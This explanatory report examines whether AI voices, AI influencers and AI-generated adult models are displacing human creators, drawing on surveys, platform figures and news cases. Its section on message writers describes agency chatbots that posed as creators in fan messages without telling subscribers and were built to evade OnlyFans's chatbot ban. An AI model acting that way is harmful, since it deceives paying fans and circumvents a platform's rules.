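# Creator economies as an early test of synthetic personas displacing human workers

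## What are synthetic personas, and how do the people they compete with earn money?

The creator economy is the markets where individuals earn money from audiences or clients for content and performance, usually through an online platform. It includes voice actors who record advertisements and audiobooks, adult performers who sell photographs and videos to subscribers, livestreamers who entertain or sell goods on camera, and influencers who build a following on social media and then endorse products to it. Its size is uncertain. *The Creator Economy* (Peres, Schreier and colleagues, 2023) cites counts ranging from 50 million to 200 million creators, and an estimated market of about $104 billion.

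All of these people sell a voice, a face or a personality, and AI can now generate all three. A synthetic persona is a character with an AI-generated face, voice or conversation, presented to an audience or client as a performer. It can model clothes, read a script, host a sale through the night or answer a fan's messages. Because a close substitute reached human performers' trades early, how much work, attention and income they lose to it bears on whether AI will replace human labour more broadly.

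VTubers are livestreamers who appear on screen as animated characters. They count as human creators rather than synthetic personas because a person speaks and jokes as the character in real time.

### How creators earn money

Peres and colleagues distinguish creators from ordinary freelancers. A freelancer sells a skill to firms that already have a job to fill, while a creator mainly tries to reach consumers directly. Voice actors work more like freelancers and adult creators mostly reach consumers directly, so their income differs accordingly.

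For a commercial, a voice actor typically charges a session fee for the recording and a usage fee for a licence to broadcast it. According to *Rates Coaching*, from the voice-acting training company GVAA, the price of the licence depends on the medium, the campaign's reach (local, regional or national) and its length, for example 13 weeks, six months or a year. Video game studios pay by the hour in session, audiobook publishers by the finished hour, and makers of online courses often by the word. In the United States, the National Association of Voice Actors' *Rates* page directs members to the performers' union SAG-AFTRA for union rates and to the GVAA guide for everything else. Because licences expire, an actor can earn again from a months-old recording when a client renews, so a client's decision not to renew can reduce the actor's income even if the actor does as much studio work as before.

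Fan platforms rely on small payments from many people. OnlyFans, the largest for adult content, gives creators 80% of what fans spend. Ball (2025), in *Briefing*, put that spending at $7.2 billion in 2024. Between 2021 and 2024, annual spending on subscriptions fell by 12%, while spending on single transactions, such as tips, paid messages and individual videos, rose by 95%. The shift matters here because paid messages are largely conversation, which a language model can write. According to IBTimes UK's *Erika Eleniak's OnlyFans Success Is Rare* (2026), creators on the site earn an average of about $1,250 a year, half probably make less than $180, and the top 1% take about a third of the payouts. Tips during broadcasts and monthly memberships are also a primary source of income for VTubers, according to *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025).

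Influencers mostly depend on companies for income. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a study of American creators, ranks sponsored content, especially brand deals, as their most common source of income. Those with the largest followings can also earn a good deal from affiliate links (a payment for each click or sale) and a share of advertising revenue. Livestream sellers rely much more on commission. In 2020 the South China Morning Post reported that a marketer had paid a popular Chinese host a fixed 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) for one event, plus 25% of sales. TikTok lets some sellers on its shopping service set the creator's commission from 1% to 80%.

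The last source of income is the platform itself. YouTube pays creators 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary videos, 45% of the revenue it allocates to them on Shorts (its brief vertical videos) and 70% of memberships and tips. A creator reportedly needs a million views to earn $2,000 from YouTube's advertising, according to *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026). Some platform money comes from a royalty pool, a fixed sum that a platform divides among creators according to their share of use. YouTube, for example, puts 30% of its net revenue from Premium subscriptions into such a pool and allocates it by watch time and views, so a larger share for one creator leaves less for the others.

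### Who gains and who loses from each kind of persona

An invented persona is a synthetic persona that depicts no particular real person. One example is Aitana López, an Instagram character from the Barcelona agency The Clueless. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*, says the business works the same way as human influencing, in that a brand briefs the operator, the two agree a fee and the operator produces the posts. Reports from 2023 put López's income, which goes to the agency, at up to $11,000 in a month, but the figure comes from the agency and no one has audited it. A human influencer who might have had the contract loses that income and will rarely know it. Dhillon (2025), in *AI avatars' lack of authenticity won't stop them*, an opinion piece by a venture investor, argues that characters from opportunistic operators may win few brand deals but still compete for platform payouts,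 while characters that brands build in-house threaten human influencers' brand deals.

A digital replica copies an identifiable real person, with or without that person's consent. In June 2025 a licensed replica of Luo Yonghao, a well-known Chinese livestream seller, hosted a sale of more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform. TechNode (2025) reported over 13 million views and 55 million yuan ($7.66 million) in goods sold, and several product categories did better than in Luo's own debut there in May. A replica lets a star sell for more hours than he could work himself. This would probably hurt lesser-known hosts, who might have filled those hours or drawn some of those viewers. The star takes a risk too, since a cheap copy may lower what people will pay for the original. *AI Clones Are Coming For The Influencer Economy* (Hill, 2026) covers both the new revenue and worries about who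 controls a likeness.

The first person to lose out to an unlicensed replica is the person it copies. Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee* relays an anonymous story from someone who recorded a library of training videos for an employer, then found their own face and voice on an AI instructor apparently made from those recordings. They lost the job, and the severance offer included a condition about their likeness. Nobody has confirmed the story, and its narrator was an employee rather than an online creator, so it is useful only as an illustration.

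A human creator who uses AI tools is not a synthetic persona, because a person still performs. Dhillon reports that 92% of creators already use generative AI, but only 39% are comfortable with a full clone of themselves, while 44% are uncomfortable. An influencer who edits a sponsored video with AI saves time and perhaps an editor's fee, in which case the editor may lose income. The influencer's own income can also be at risk, because some brands now forbid such tools by contract, as Peterson (2026) reports in *Why brands are writing no-AI clauses into creator deals*.

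Viewers often cannot tell which of these they are watching. Disclosure labels, which state that content or a performer is AI-generated, are meant to help. TikTok, for example, asks for one on realistic AI posts.

### How a recording becomes a copy

Training data are the recordings, images and text from which an AI model learns. Developers train a speech model on a very large number of recordings paired with the words spoken in them. Each time the model predicts a sound incorrectly, the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After enough rounds, those numbers capture general patterns of speech, such as how the voice falls at the end of a sentence, what a question sounds like, and how an accent changes a vowel. The model does not ordinarily store the recordings for playback, though models can sometimes reproduce pieces of what they trained on. Image models learn in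 much the same way from pictures and captions.

Copying one person's voice is a separate and much smaller step. The model already has the general pattern of speech, so it only needs to estimate how that voice differs in features such as pitch, roughness and pace. A short sample, sometimes only a few seconds, can be enough. The model can then produce sentences the speaker never said. Faces work similarly. As Rijo describes, operators typically adapt an image model on a set of reference pictures so that the same face recurs across hundreds of posts.

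So a performer can object that their work, along with that of many thousands of others, helped train a model that now competes with all of them, or that somebody copied them in particular. A voice actor whom nobody has ever cloned may still have the first complaint, which is much harder to trace because any one actor's recordings are a tiny share of the data.

### What counts as displacement

Displacement means that human creators lose work, audience or income because of AI competition. It has at least four measures, which can disagree: jobs lost, prices, audience attention and exit from the market. Suppose 100 voice actors share 1,000 jobs a year, with 400 simple phone menus at $50 each and 600 demanding advertisements at $300 each. Synthetic voices then take all the phone menus, and 30 actors who relied on that work leave the market. Meanwhile, people listen to more audio of every kind.

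| Measure (invented figures) | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for human actors | 1,000 | 600 |
| Average price per job | $200 | $300 |
| Hours of listening to human voices | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Human share of all listening | 100% | 55% |
| Actors still working | 100 | 70 |

The average price has risen by half because the cheap jobs have dropped out of the average, though no client pays more for any job. Total income has fallen from $200,000 to $180,000, but income per working actor has risen from $2,000 to about $2,570, because a survey of working actors misses the 30 who left. Someone who looked only at prices, or only at the actors still working, would conclude that AI had been good for voice actors.

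Three narrower terms distinguish such cases. Crowding out is when human creators produce less or leave a market because AI supply has entered it, as the 30 actors did. Dilution is a fall in the average creator's income or attention because supply grows faster than demand, with or without AI. In 2024, according to figures in Outlook Business' *OnlyFans Owner Received $701Mn in Dividends as Platform Eyes Multibillion-Dollar Sale*, fans' payments on OnlyFans grew 9%, from $6.6 billion to $7.2 billion, but creator accounts grew 13%, so spending per account fell by roughly 3%. Many accounts are idle, and nothing in these figures points to AI as the cause. The human premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for a product because a person made or performed it. If a client would pay $40 for a synthetic reading and $60 for an equally good human one, the premium is $20. The $300 advertisements in the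 table may carry no premium if clients choose humans for them only because the synthetic version is worse.

### Separating AI from everything else

Incomes fall for many reasons, including recessions, changes to a platform's algorithm and bad luck, so a drop alone does not identify the cause. Comparing creators with one another does not settle it either. According to *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of earnings on the membership site Patreon, creators choose platforms to suit their content and audience, so a gap in earnings between platforms may reflect who joined rather than what the platform did. The study suggests following the same creator across a switch of platform, or finding an outside shock to the algorithm. The sudden release of an AI tool can serve as a similar shock.

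Difference-in-differences is the usual method for such events. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose narrators' monthly income fell by $200, from $1,000 to $800, in the year after a voice generator came out. Over the same year, the monthly income of live-event hosts, whom the software cannot replace, fell by $100, from $1,500 to $1,400. Whatever hurt the hosts presumably hurt the narrators as well, so the method attributes only the remaining $100 to AI. The two groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that their incomes would have moved in parallel without the software. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the two moved together in earlier years.

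The comparison is also skewed if narrators who lose work start hosting events and push down the hosts' pay, which is quite likely in these markets. Suppose this accounts for $40 of the hosts' $100 drop. Then the general slump lowered pay by only $60, and the true effect of AI on narrators is $140, not the estimated $100. If the poorest narrators quit, the average for those who remain goes up, so a careful study follows the same people throughout, including the ones who leave.

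### Why AI could reach these markets early

The product is digital, so a client can swap one audio file for another without changing anything else about an advertisement, and a synthetic persona reaches its audience through the same apps as a human one. Sellers are also mostly self-employed, and Peres and colleagues describe creators as independent agents, so a buyer who switches to AI usually doesn't have to dismiss anyone, give notice or consult a works council. Contracts are short as well. If a usage licence lasts 13 weeks, the client can choose again between a human and a machine up to four times a year.

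The same features make lost work hard to see. A voice actor who stops getting jobs does not appear in any count of layoffs, and may go on calling herself a voice actor for years.

Some kinds of creator work are more exposed to competition from synthetic personas than others. A firm that wants a script read aloud has little reason to care who reads it, but a fan who has followed one streamer for years may care a great deal. Dhillon cited early results from Instagram in which human creators drew more engagement than AI influencers, but those AI characters were mostly stylised, and more realistic ones came later. Paid messages fall in between, because the fan is paying for a particular person but can't see who types the reply.

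## Are AI voices taking work from voice actors?

Some voice actors know they have lost work to synthetic voices because their clients told them so. The total loss across the trade is much harder to estimate. Journalists most often quote figures from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit that surveys voice actors and also campaigns for AI legislation.

### What voice actors report

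NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) surveyed 1,379 people between 22 January and 22 February and found that 21% had knowingly lost work to a synthetic voice. NAVA published this main result in June in a press release titled *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs to AI* (2026), but the number in that headline was from the previous year.

Reports of the 2025 result vary between 14% and 15%. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) drew 1,305 responses, and NAVA (2025) gave the result as "nearly 15 percent" in a June release. In 2026 it reported a rise of six points, which is consistent with 15%. The 14% comes from a Chinese gaming site, in 3DM's *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026), and is probably the same number rounded down. The site's headline also misreports the 21% as the share of voice actors who are already out of work. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024) asked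 whether people had "ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice", and a job in this trade can be one afternoon's recording.

If NAVA has kept the word "ever" since then, the 21% is a running total. It would rise every year as long as some people lost a job to AI for the first time, even if losses were slowing. With two random samples of this size, a six-point rise would be about four times the standard error, too large to be a fluke of small samples. But that calculation only accounts for chance, and NAVA didn't sample at random.

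NAVA also asked people how they had found out. Some heard it from the client, who told them the synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Others had a client's work stop with little or no notice, and some came across a synthetic version of their own voice in public. A client's explanation is good evidence that AI took the job, but an unexplained loss of work is much weaker evidence because clients stop sending work for many reasons. In *Engaging Your Friendly Freelancer’s Services*, Brandt (2026) describes a company that gave her and a colleague many voice jobs a month for years, until US tariffs hit its biggest customer.

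The 2026 questionnaire included a question about earnings in 2025 from respondents' own synthetic voices, but NAVA left those earnings out of its press release. In 2025, 60% said they would be open to an ethically made synthetic version of their voice. British voice actors seem to expect little money from cloning. In *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025), the British site Voiceovers' survey of its subscribers, the share who saw it as easy passive income fell from around 10% to 3% in a year.

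### What the surveys miss

Respondents to NAVA's survey chose to take part. NAVA recruited them through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list, which grew from around 3,000 names in 2025 to around 4,000 in 2026. Actors who are angry about AI have more reason than most to respond, which would push the figure up. People who have given up voice work have probably left the Facebook groups, which would push it down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

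The word "knowingly" also excludes many lost jobs. A client who chooses software from the start never holds an audition, so no actor can report losing the job. Many of the voice actors interviewed for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) had not known how others would reuse their recordings, and many actors permanently sign away their rights for a single fee. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of reported harms from synthetic voices, includes a celebrity voice actor who found that a well-known game had been released with an AI voice in the pick-ups, the short re-recordings of single lines for which a studio would normally call the actor back.

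The 21% is a share of people, so an actor who lost one $50 phone menu job counts the same as one who lost their main client.

The British survey asked about income but not whether AI had caused any change. About 65% of respondents reported lower income and nearly 25% higher. A year earlier, close to three quarters had reported a fall and only 13% a rise. Voice software improved over that year, so if it were the main cause of falling incomes, one would expect the results to have got worse, though some of the hardest-hit people may have left by then. Some respondents also thought the market was oversaturated and described the trade's problems as "not solely AI related". The report gives no sample size, and its respondents subscribe to a site that finds them work, so they are more attentive to their careers than most. Still, only 30% now earn over 95% of their income from voice work, down from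 around 40% two years earlier, which looks like a slow shift towards side jobs.

AAVA, Australia's voice actors' association, opened a survey called *Voice Actors & AI* (2026) to tell the government how AI has affected the careers of the association's members.

### Which kinds of work are going

Corporate narration, online courses and phone menus are the obvious first candidates for AI voices because clients want a clear, even reading, budgets are small and scripts change often. If a company changes one rule in its safety training, it has to book the actor again, whereas with software someone can edit the text and export a new file. Reliable numbers are scarce. Longport's *AI has wiped out another industry*, on an investor site, reports that 90% of in-car navigation systems and over half of online education platforms used AI voices by 2024, but gives no source. Even if those figures are right,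 they measure adoption rather than lost work. Navigation systems used computer voices long before the current generation of AI, so much of that 90% was never work for voice actors.

Advertising pays better, but listeners give advertisers little reason to insist on a human voice. *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (Coats, 2026) reports a blind test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners scored AI and human voice-overs almost identically. Their reactions diverged only once they learned which was which. An advertiser that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore loses very little, at least with listeners. Lost advertising work could also be unusually hard to see, because an actor whose licence lapses may never learn what replaced the recording.

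In games, AI can take over part of a role, such as the pick-ups (short follow-up recordings), so that the actor keeps the character but loses those paid hours. Whiting (2025) writes in *‘I can’t be friends with the machine’* that AI has hit voice actors in games especially hard, because many are contract workers and some game companies are already short of money. Whiting's evidence is mostly personal testimony, such as a video by the actor Thomas G. Burt that the Australian performers' union circulated.

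Dubbers can also lose work, however well they perform, when producers decide to generate an entire show with AI. Producers of Chinese ultrashort dramas, which are serials made for phones, used to hire dubbers when an actor's voice didn't suit the character. AI productions now make up more than 95% of these dramas, according to a report by the Chinese financial magazine Caixin that The Ankler relayed. A show generated entirely by AI has no on-screen actor to dub.

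### Audiobooks

The best public data are on audiobooks, where AI-narrated titles make up a sizeable share of new releases but almost none of the sales.

VoxBooster (2026), a vendor's blog, puts the AI share of new audiobook releases in 2025 at 23%, crediting the Audio Publishers Association (APA), the US trade body, and the magazine Publishers Weekly. A vendor has an interest in a high number, but the claim is at least the right order of magnitude. Self-Publishing Advice reports that active audiobook titles grew by 43% in a year to 750,000, an increase of roughly 225,000, and attributes a large part of the growth to AI narration. An AI share of 23% would be about 52,000 of those new titles. For comparison, Audible, the largest audiobook seller, had over 40,000 titles with its "Virtual Voice" label in early 2026, according to The New Publishing Standard's *How audio, text, and the physical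 book are becoming one*, or 50,000 to 60,000 or more according to VoxBooster, though it built that catalogue over more than one year.

AI-narrated books brought in 0.03% of sales revenue in 2025, according to infoDOCKET's (2026) summary of the APA's June report. With total sales of $2.43 billion, that is around $730,000 for the whole country. Self-Publishing Advice finds this hard to believe, and the figure may well be too low if the APA's data miss many self-published books. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be under half a percent.

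Listening figures lead to much the same conclusion. Friedman, who writes a newsletter on the book business, reports that Audible has announced more than 50 million minutes of AI audio listening. Across 40,000 titles, that is an average of about 21 hours each, or two or three complete listens to an ordinary book.

So most of these titles probably took no work from a narrator. A human-narrated audiobook has traditionally cost $3,000 to $6,000 to produce. The author of a book with three listeners would never have paid that, so without AI the book would have stayed in print only. Narrators who record modestly successful books for publishers are more at risk, because without AI those publishers would have hired someone. The APA's totals can't show whether these narrators are losing work, because overall sales grew by 9% in 2025, and that growth could easily hide a loss in one part of the market.

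Listeners' views of AI narration depend on how they are asked. Edison Research surveyed 1,706 spoken-word listeners for the APA in February 2026 and found that willingness to try an AI-narrated book had dropped from 70% to 61% in a year. Only 16% of audiobook listeners had heard one. Yet when more than 1,000 US fiction listeners heard excerpts without choosing the type of narration, they rated an AI version with a cast of voices above human narration, according to a release on the site of the research firm SSRS. The experiment assigned people at random, but the company that sells the AI product released the result, and the cast of several voices may have been part of the appeal. Children may care least about who narrates. In School Library Journal's *From a Young Age, Children Tune in to Audiobooks*, a survey of nearly 500 public librarians, respondents reported that most young listeners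 don't mind.

Together with the radio test, this suggests that many people dislike the idea of AI narration more than its sound. If so, narrators' protection depends a good deal on whether listeners know that a voice is AI.

### Evidence from freelance marketplaces

Freelance marketplaces should give a better answer than surveys. Clients post jobs there publicly, so the number of posts falls when clients switch to software, even if actors never hear about the switch. Several good studies use this kind of data, but none of those below measures voice-over separately before and after synthetic voices became convincing.

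*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) uses about 1.39 million job posts from a large marketplace between July 2021 and July 2023. It groups the posts by the skills clients asked for, then uses difference-in-differences to compare jobs that AI seemed able to do with jobs that needed more manual work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21% more than posts in the comparison group. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17% more.

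This comparison puts voice-over in the wrong group. The researchers classed it under "audio services", together with music and sound design, and used audio services as part of the supposedly less affected group. They based this on an index of how exposed each occupation is to language models. For the index, they matched audio services to sound engineering technicians, whose work has little in common with a voice actor's, and a language model doesn't speak anyway. If synthetic voices were already reducing demand for audio work, the study would slightly understate the damage to writers and could not show the damage to voice actors.

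The raw figures show no collapse in audio work in that period. Audio services rose from 0.9% of the posts in the sample to 1.07% after ChatGPT's release, while writing fell from about 10% to under 8%. But the data end in July 2023, when cloned voices were still fairly poor.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the same time limit, since its job posts end in September 2023. It sorted over 3 million posts into 116 finer groups and found that demand for writing and translation was 20% to 50% lower than it would otherwise have been. The drop was sharpest for jobs of one to three weeks. Voice-over may follow the same pattern, since many recordings are short, separate jobs that a client can give to software.

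A fall in job posts can also overstate the average freelancer's loss. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study of work histories on the marketplace Upwork, in which freelancers in writing jobs got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release.

The only recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by employees of OpenAI and Upwork, neither of which is neutral. It lists the 15 categories whose share of Upwork's posts rose the most between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the 15 whose share fell the most. Voice-over is on neither list. The smallest fall listed is 0.09 percentage points, so voice-over's share fell by no more than that, unless Upwork files it under another heading.

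Voice-over's absence from the list is only limited reassurance, because a small category has few percentage points to lose. If voice-over made up 0.3% of posts, a drop of 0.09 points would remove almost a third of it and still not make the list. Chin and colleagues also found no simple pattern across the site. Of 63 categories, 43 moved in the direction one would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, and 20 did not.

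A proper study would count voice-over separately from music and sound design, cover about 2022 to the present, and compare it with work that synthetic speech can't replace. It would still miss work that comes through agents and regular clients, which includes much of the better-paid work.

### The Chinese cases

The most detailed accounts of individuals losing work come from China, where cheap voice-cloning tools arrived in a huge market for short videos. Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He's Human*, from July 2026, follows Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old freelancer who narrates film summaries. He was earning around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) a month, and up to 30,000 in busy months. In 2023 a friend sent him a clip in a voice like his, though it still had awkward pauses. By 2024 the copies were better, and former clients used AI voices instead of hiring him. Others offered him a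 much lower rate to use an AI version of his voice. Such an offer is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it leaves little doubt about what replaced him.

After several of Shen's videos went viral, clients would accept only the delivery that the platforms' algorithms had rewarded. As a result, there was a great deal of public audio of him in one consistent style, which is ideal for cloning.

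The copies then damaged the work he still had. Since 2025 platforms have sometimes flagged his real recordings as AI-generated, which can cut the views and earnings of the client who paid for them. When one client complained, the platform's agent said he had heard the voice so often that he assumed it was AI. So even a client who wants a human and will pay for one has a reason to avoid Shen.

*AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026), a profile in the Yangcheng Evening News, describes a voice actor who refused a platform's offer of a single payment for the AI rights to his voice. He was tempted, but his wife objected, and he concluded that nobody would need to hire him if endless copies were on the market. He belongs to a chat group of more than 400 voice actors with similar problems, and he has gone to court over a voice model that sounds like him.

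A production company sent Ciya Liu, a 28-year-old dubber in the Sixth Tone article, clips to re-record. They sounded like her, down to small flaws in her pronunciation, but she didn't recognise the pauses. The company denied training an AI on her voice, and her suspicion that it had done so remains unproven. But it later told its freelance dubbers to accept a 10% pay cut or wait for their money, and indicated that this would be their last job together because it was moving to AI-made dramas.

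Xu Ziqi, 30, moved from audiobooks to drama dubbing as AI took over narration. She says that narrators used to get 80 yuan or more an hour for audiobooks but some now offer to do the work for half as much, and that chat groups that used to list dozens of jobs a day may now list only a handful over several days. Her own income has been rising, but she is considering leaving the industry.

Other Chinese reports make stronger claims with less evidence. In July 2026 the Xi'an city broadcaster reported in *AI克隆人声泛滥配音演员收入暴跌八成，从业者联名抵制呼吁立法* (西安广播电视台, 2026) that voice packs were on sale for as little as one fen, a hundredth of a yuan, and that many people's incomes had fallen by 80%. The short item did not say how many people had lost that much income. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026), also reports lost contracts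 and income, but it adds no independent evidence because software wrote the summary from news coverage.

The protests are easier to confirm. In March 2026 the dubbing studio 729 Voice and dozens of established actors declared that they had never authorised anyone to clone their voices, and some video makers took down infringing clips (OECD, *Chinese Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning, Content Creators Remove Infringing Videos*, 2026). The South Korean newspaper 경향신문 reported that a national committee of actors and voice actors condemned unauthorised use of performers' voices and images on 2 April.

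The experiences of Shen, Liu and Xu can't show how common such losses are across the trade, because journalists picked them for their stories and industry estimates put China's pool of voice workers in the hundreds of thousands. Their experiences also come from a part of the market where clients want large amounts of cheap narration in a familiar style. Losses might be much smaller among actors hired to interpret a script.

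## Are AI-generated models taking subscribers from adult creators?

AI-generated models now earn real money on at least one fan platform, but their sales are small next to what fans spend on human creators. Nobody knows how much of the money spent on AI models would otherwise have gone to a person. So far the clearest losers are the writers hired to answer messages in a creator's name, whom most fans have never heard of.

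### What a fan platform sells

A fan platform sells access to one creator at a time. According to *OnlyFans*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, creators on the site can charge a monthly subscription, sell individual posts and private messages, stream live and message all their followers at once. OnlyFans told the British regulator Ofcom that users must give payment card details before they can see any photo or video, even a free one.

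Conversation matters as much as pictures because fans can't easily get it free elsewhere. Anyone can copy a photo, but a personal reply is valuable mainly to the fan who receives it. *AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention*, a note from the investor research firm Sacra, ranks paid messages, custom replies and one-to-one offers as the most profitable activities on OnlyFans, which fits the platform's shift from subscriptions to single purchases. A creator can answer only so many fans in a day, which limits her earnings from these activities. Software doesn't have that limit, so an AI persona can compete on attention as well as looks.

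### What the three platforms allow

OnlyFans accepts AI images only if they clearly show the account's verified owner, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. So a creator can post generated pictures of herself, but an operator can't open an account for a character who doesn't exist. The platform's May 2026 terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026), also require a conspicuous caption such as #ai. In 2024, the terms also forbade creators to use a chatbot for chats or direct messages, according to Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024).

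Fansly, an OnlyFans rival, prohibited photorealistic AI-generated content in June 2025, according to Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026). 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* describes a Fansly rule change that also banned chatbots and image generators that respond to users' prompts. Fansly blamed payment processors for at least part of that change, so protecting human creators may not have been the aim.

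Fanvue, a smaller platform with founders in London, accepts invented personas. It requires their operators to disclose the use of AI clearly in the profile, the caption or a watermark, and it bars AI media that show any real person other than the account owner. The label is easy to miss, though. Fanvue tells fans in *How do I know if a creator is AI?* to scroll to the bottom of a creator's bio before subscribing, and it won't refund anyone who overlooked the tag.

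Under Fanvue's *Creator Terms & Conditions* (2025), the operator of an AI character must pass an identity and liveness check. The operator then keeps 80% of sales, the same share as a human creator. A change listed in Fanvue's *API Access & Usage Policy Updates* (2026) bars human creators from wearing masks or other coverings that prevent identification, but lets AI characters wear them. Someone who wants to stay anonymous to fans may therefore find it easier to run an AI character than to appear in person.

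OnlyFans's ban on invented personas only partly protects its human creators, because competition for fans mostly starts on other sites. Hinchliffe (2026) explains in *How OnlyFans plans to expand into financial services—and go public* that OnlyFans has traditionally not recommended creators to its users, so fans find them on sites such as X and Reddit and then look up the account. A human creator who advertises there can lose a fan to an invented persona on Fanvue. The two platforms' rules therefore don't create a clean experiment in which OnlyFans creators are sheltered from AI competition and Fanvue creators are exposed to it.

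The two platforms also attract different people, since operators of AI characters go where they can open accounts. When Fansly banned photorealistic personas, some operators probably moved to Fanvue, where their sales would look like new demand. Fanvue's sales still show that some fans will pay for an AI character, although some of those fans may not have noticed the AI label.

### How much fans spend on AI personas

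AI personas accounted for about 15% of fan spending on Fanvue, and the top ones earned $10,000 to $20,000 or more a month, according to Sacra's *Fanvue Embraces Synthetic Creator Infrastructure*. The 15% is Fanvue's own estimate and seems to date from around April 2025, since Sacra's *Fanvue as Synthetic Creator Marketplace* draws on research from that time. All the Fanvue figures come from the company or from analysts who write for investors.

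Fanvue has grown quickly since then. Sacra estimates that its run rate (recent income scaled up to a full year) rose from $40 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2025. In a July 2026 press release, *H1* (2026), Fanvue announced a run rate of $200 million, double the level five months earlier. It is unclear whether these figures are everything fans pay or only Fanvue's cut of about 20%. The table covers both possibilities, assuming that AI personas still account for 15% of sales.

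| | If $200 million is all fan spending | If $200 million is Fanvue's 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fan spending on Fanvue | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Spending on AI personas (15%) | $30 million | $150 million |
| Compared with fan spending on OnlyFans in 2025 ($7.85 billion) | 0.4% | 1.9% |

If the AI share has doubled since early 2025, the higher estimate becomes $300 million, or just under 4%. These estimates exclude personas that sell through other sites or pass as human.

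Some of this spending may be money that human creators would never have received. If half of the $150 million would otherwise have gone to them, they would have lost $75 million in sales, or $60 million after a platform's 20% cut. That is about 1% of what OnlyFans pays out in a year. The half is an assumption, and the true share could be anything from none to all.

OnlyFans is still growing. In the year to November 2025, its revenue rose 10% and its pre-tax profit rose 5% to $715 million, according to Benzinga's *OnlyFans Owner Took More Than $700 Million in Dividends Before His Death* (2026). Hinchliffe puts the revenue at $1.55 billion, the company's 20% share of $7.85 billion in fan spending. That leaves about $6.3 billion for creators, compared with the $5.8 billion that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported for 2024.

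Creator accounts grew 9% to 5.0 million, according to Sacra's *OnlyFans*, so the payout per account hardly changed. But Hinchliffe counts only 2.5 million active creators. If nearly all the money goes to them, they average about $2,500 a year, twice the figure IBTimes UK reported.

These totals show no sign of a mass departure of fans to AI personas. Fan spending on OnlyFans rose by about $630 million in 2025, several times the higher estimate for all the AI personas on Fanvue. However, these accounts end in November 2025, before Fanvue's latest doubling. They could also hide losses among less successful creators, because payouts are so concentrated that a good year for the top 1% could offset a bad year for thousands of others.

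Fan accounts on OnlyFans grew 16% in 2025, twice as fast as spending, so the average account spent about 7% less. Some fans may have been spending more on AI characters elsewhere. The average could also have fallen because new accounts spend little, even if no existing fan cut back.

### Who writes the messages

On many popular OnlyFans accounts, an agency employs "chatters" who pose as the creator in messages and try to sell to fans. In 2024 Reuters found that some agencies had started to replace chatters with software without telling subscribers.

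One of these agencies, NEO, managed about 70 creators, and its chief executive, Luc Jaris, said that perhaps half of them used its chatbot, FlirtFlow. Dozens more creators at about 20 other agencies used it. The chatbot starts with small talk and collects details such as where the fan lives, why he hates his boss and what his dog is called. It asks for money only later. Jaris said it could write and send messages without a human and without OnlyFans detecting it, although the site's terms banned chatbots.

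A cheaper product, from the Australian company Botly, cost $15 a month and drafted replies for a person to edit or send. Its founder argued that this got around the ban because a human still sent each message. Botly said more than 100,000 chats a month used its software. One chatter can probably handle more fans with a tool like this, so an agency may need fewer chatters.

Jaris said software worked best for accounts so busy that even 14 chatters might be too few. He said it did worse with a small group of fans who were used to personal attention and more likely to become suspicious, and that human chatters still did better with fans who had niche interests. If he was right, small creators who know their regulars had some protection. But he was selling the product, and language models have improved a great deal since mid-2024.

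Reuters did not count the chatters who had lost work. Chatters are in an unusually weak position because fans are supposed to believe that the creator is typing. Some fans might pay extra for a human reply, but they can't reward a writer whose existence the agency conceals. Automation saves the creator and her agency wages and lets them answer at any hour. That advantage may not last once every account replies instantly, and Sacra argues that cheap automated attention will reduce what fans pay for human time.

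### Creators who license a copy of themselves

Some creators openly sell an AI version of themselves. The best-known example is Amouranth, a streamer and OnlyFans star whose chatbot made $34,000 on its first day, according to Passionfruit. That figure gives little idea of what an ordinary creator could earn, because Amouranth has millions of followers and sales were probably near their peak on launch day.

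Amouranth's fans reach her chatbot through a separate link because it isn't available on OnlyFans. OnlyFans lets creators post labelled AI pictures of themselves but doesn't let an AI chat for them, so they have to offer chat, the most profitable use of a replica, on another site. This is easier for a star whose fans will follow her than for someone with 200 subscribers.

Fanvue allows much more. It lets human creators automate messages, voice notes and replies while they are offline, according to Sacra, which credits both these tools and invented personas for the platform's growth. This makes the 15% figure harder to interpret. It covers accounts whose performer is synthetic, but some of the other 85% comes from conversations that software conducts for a real person, who keeps the income.

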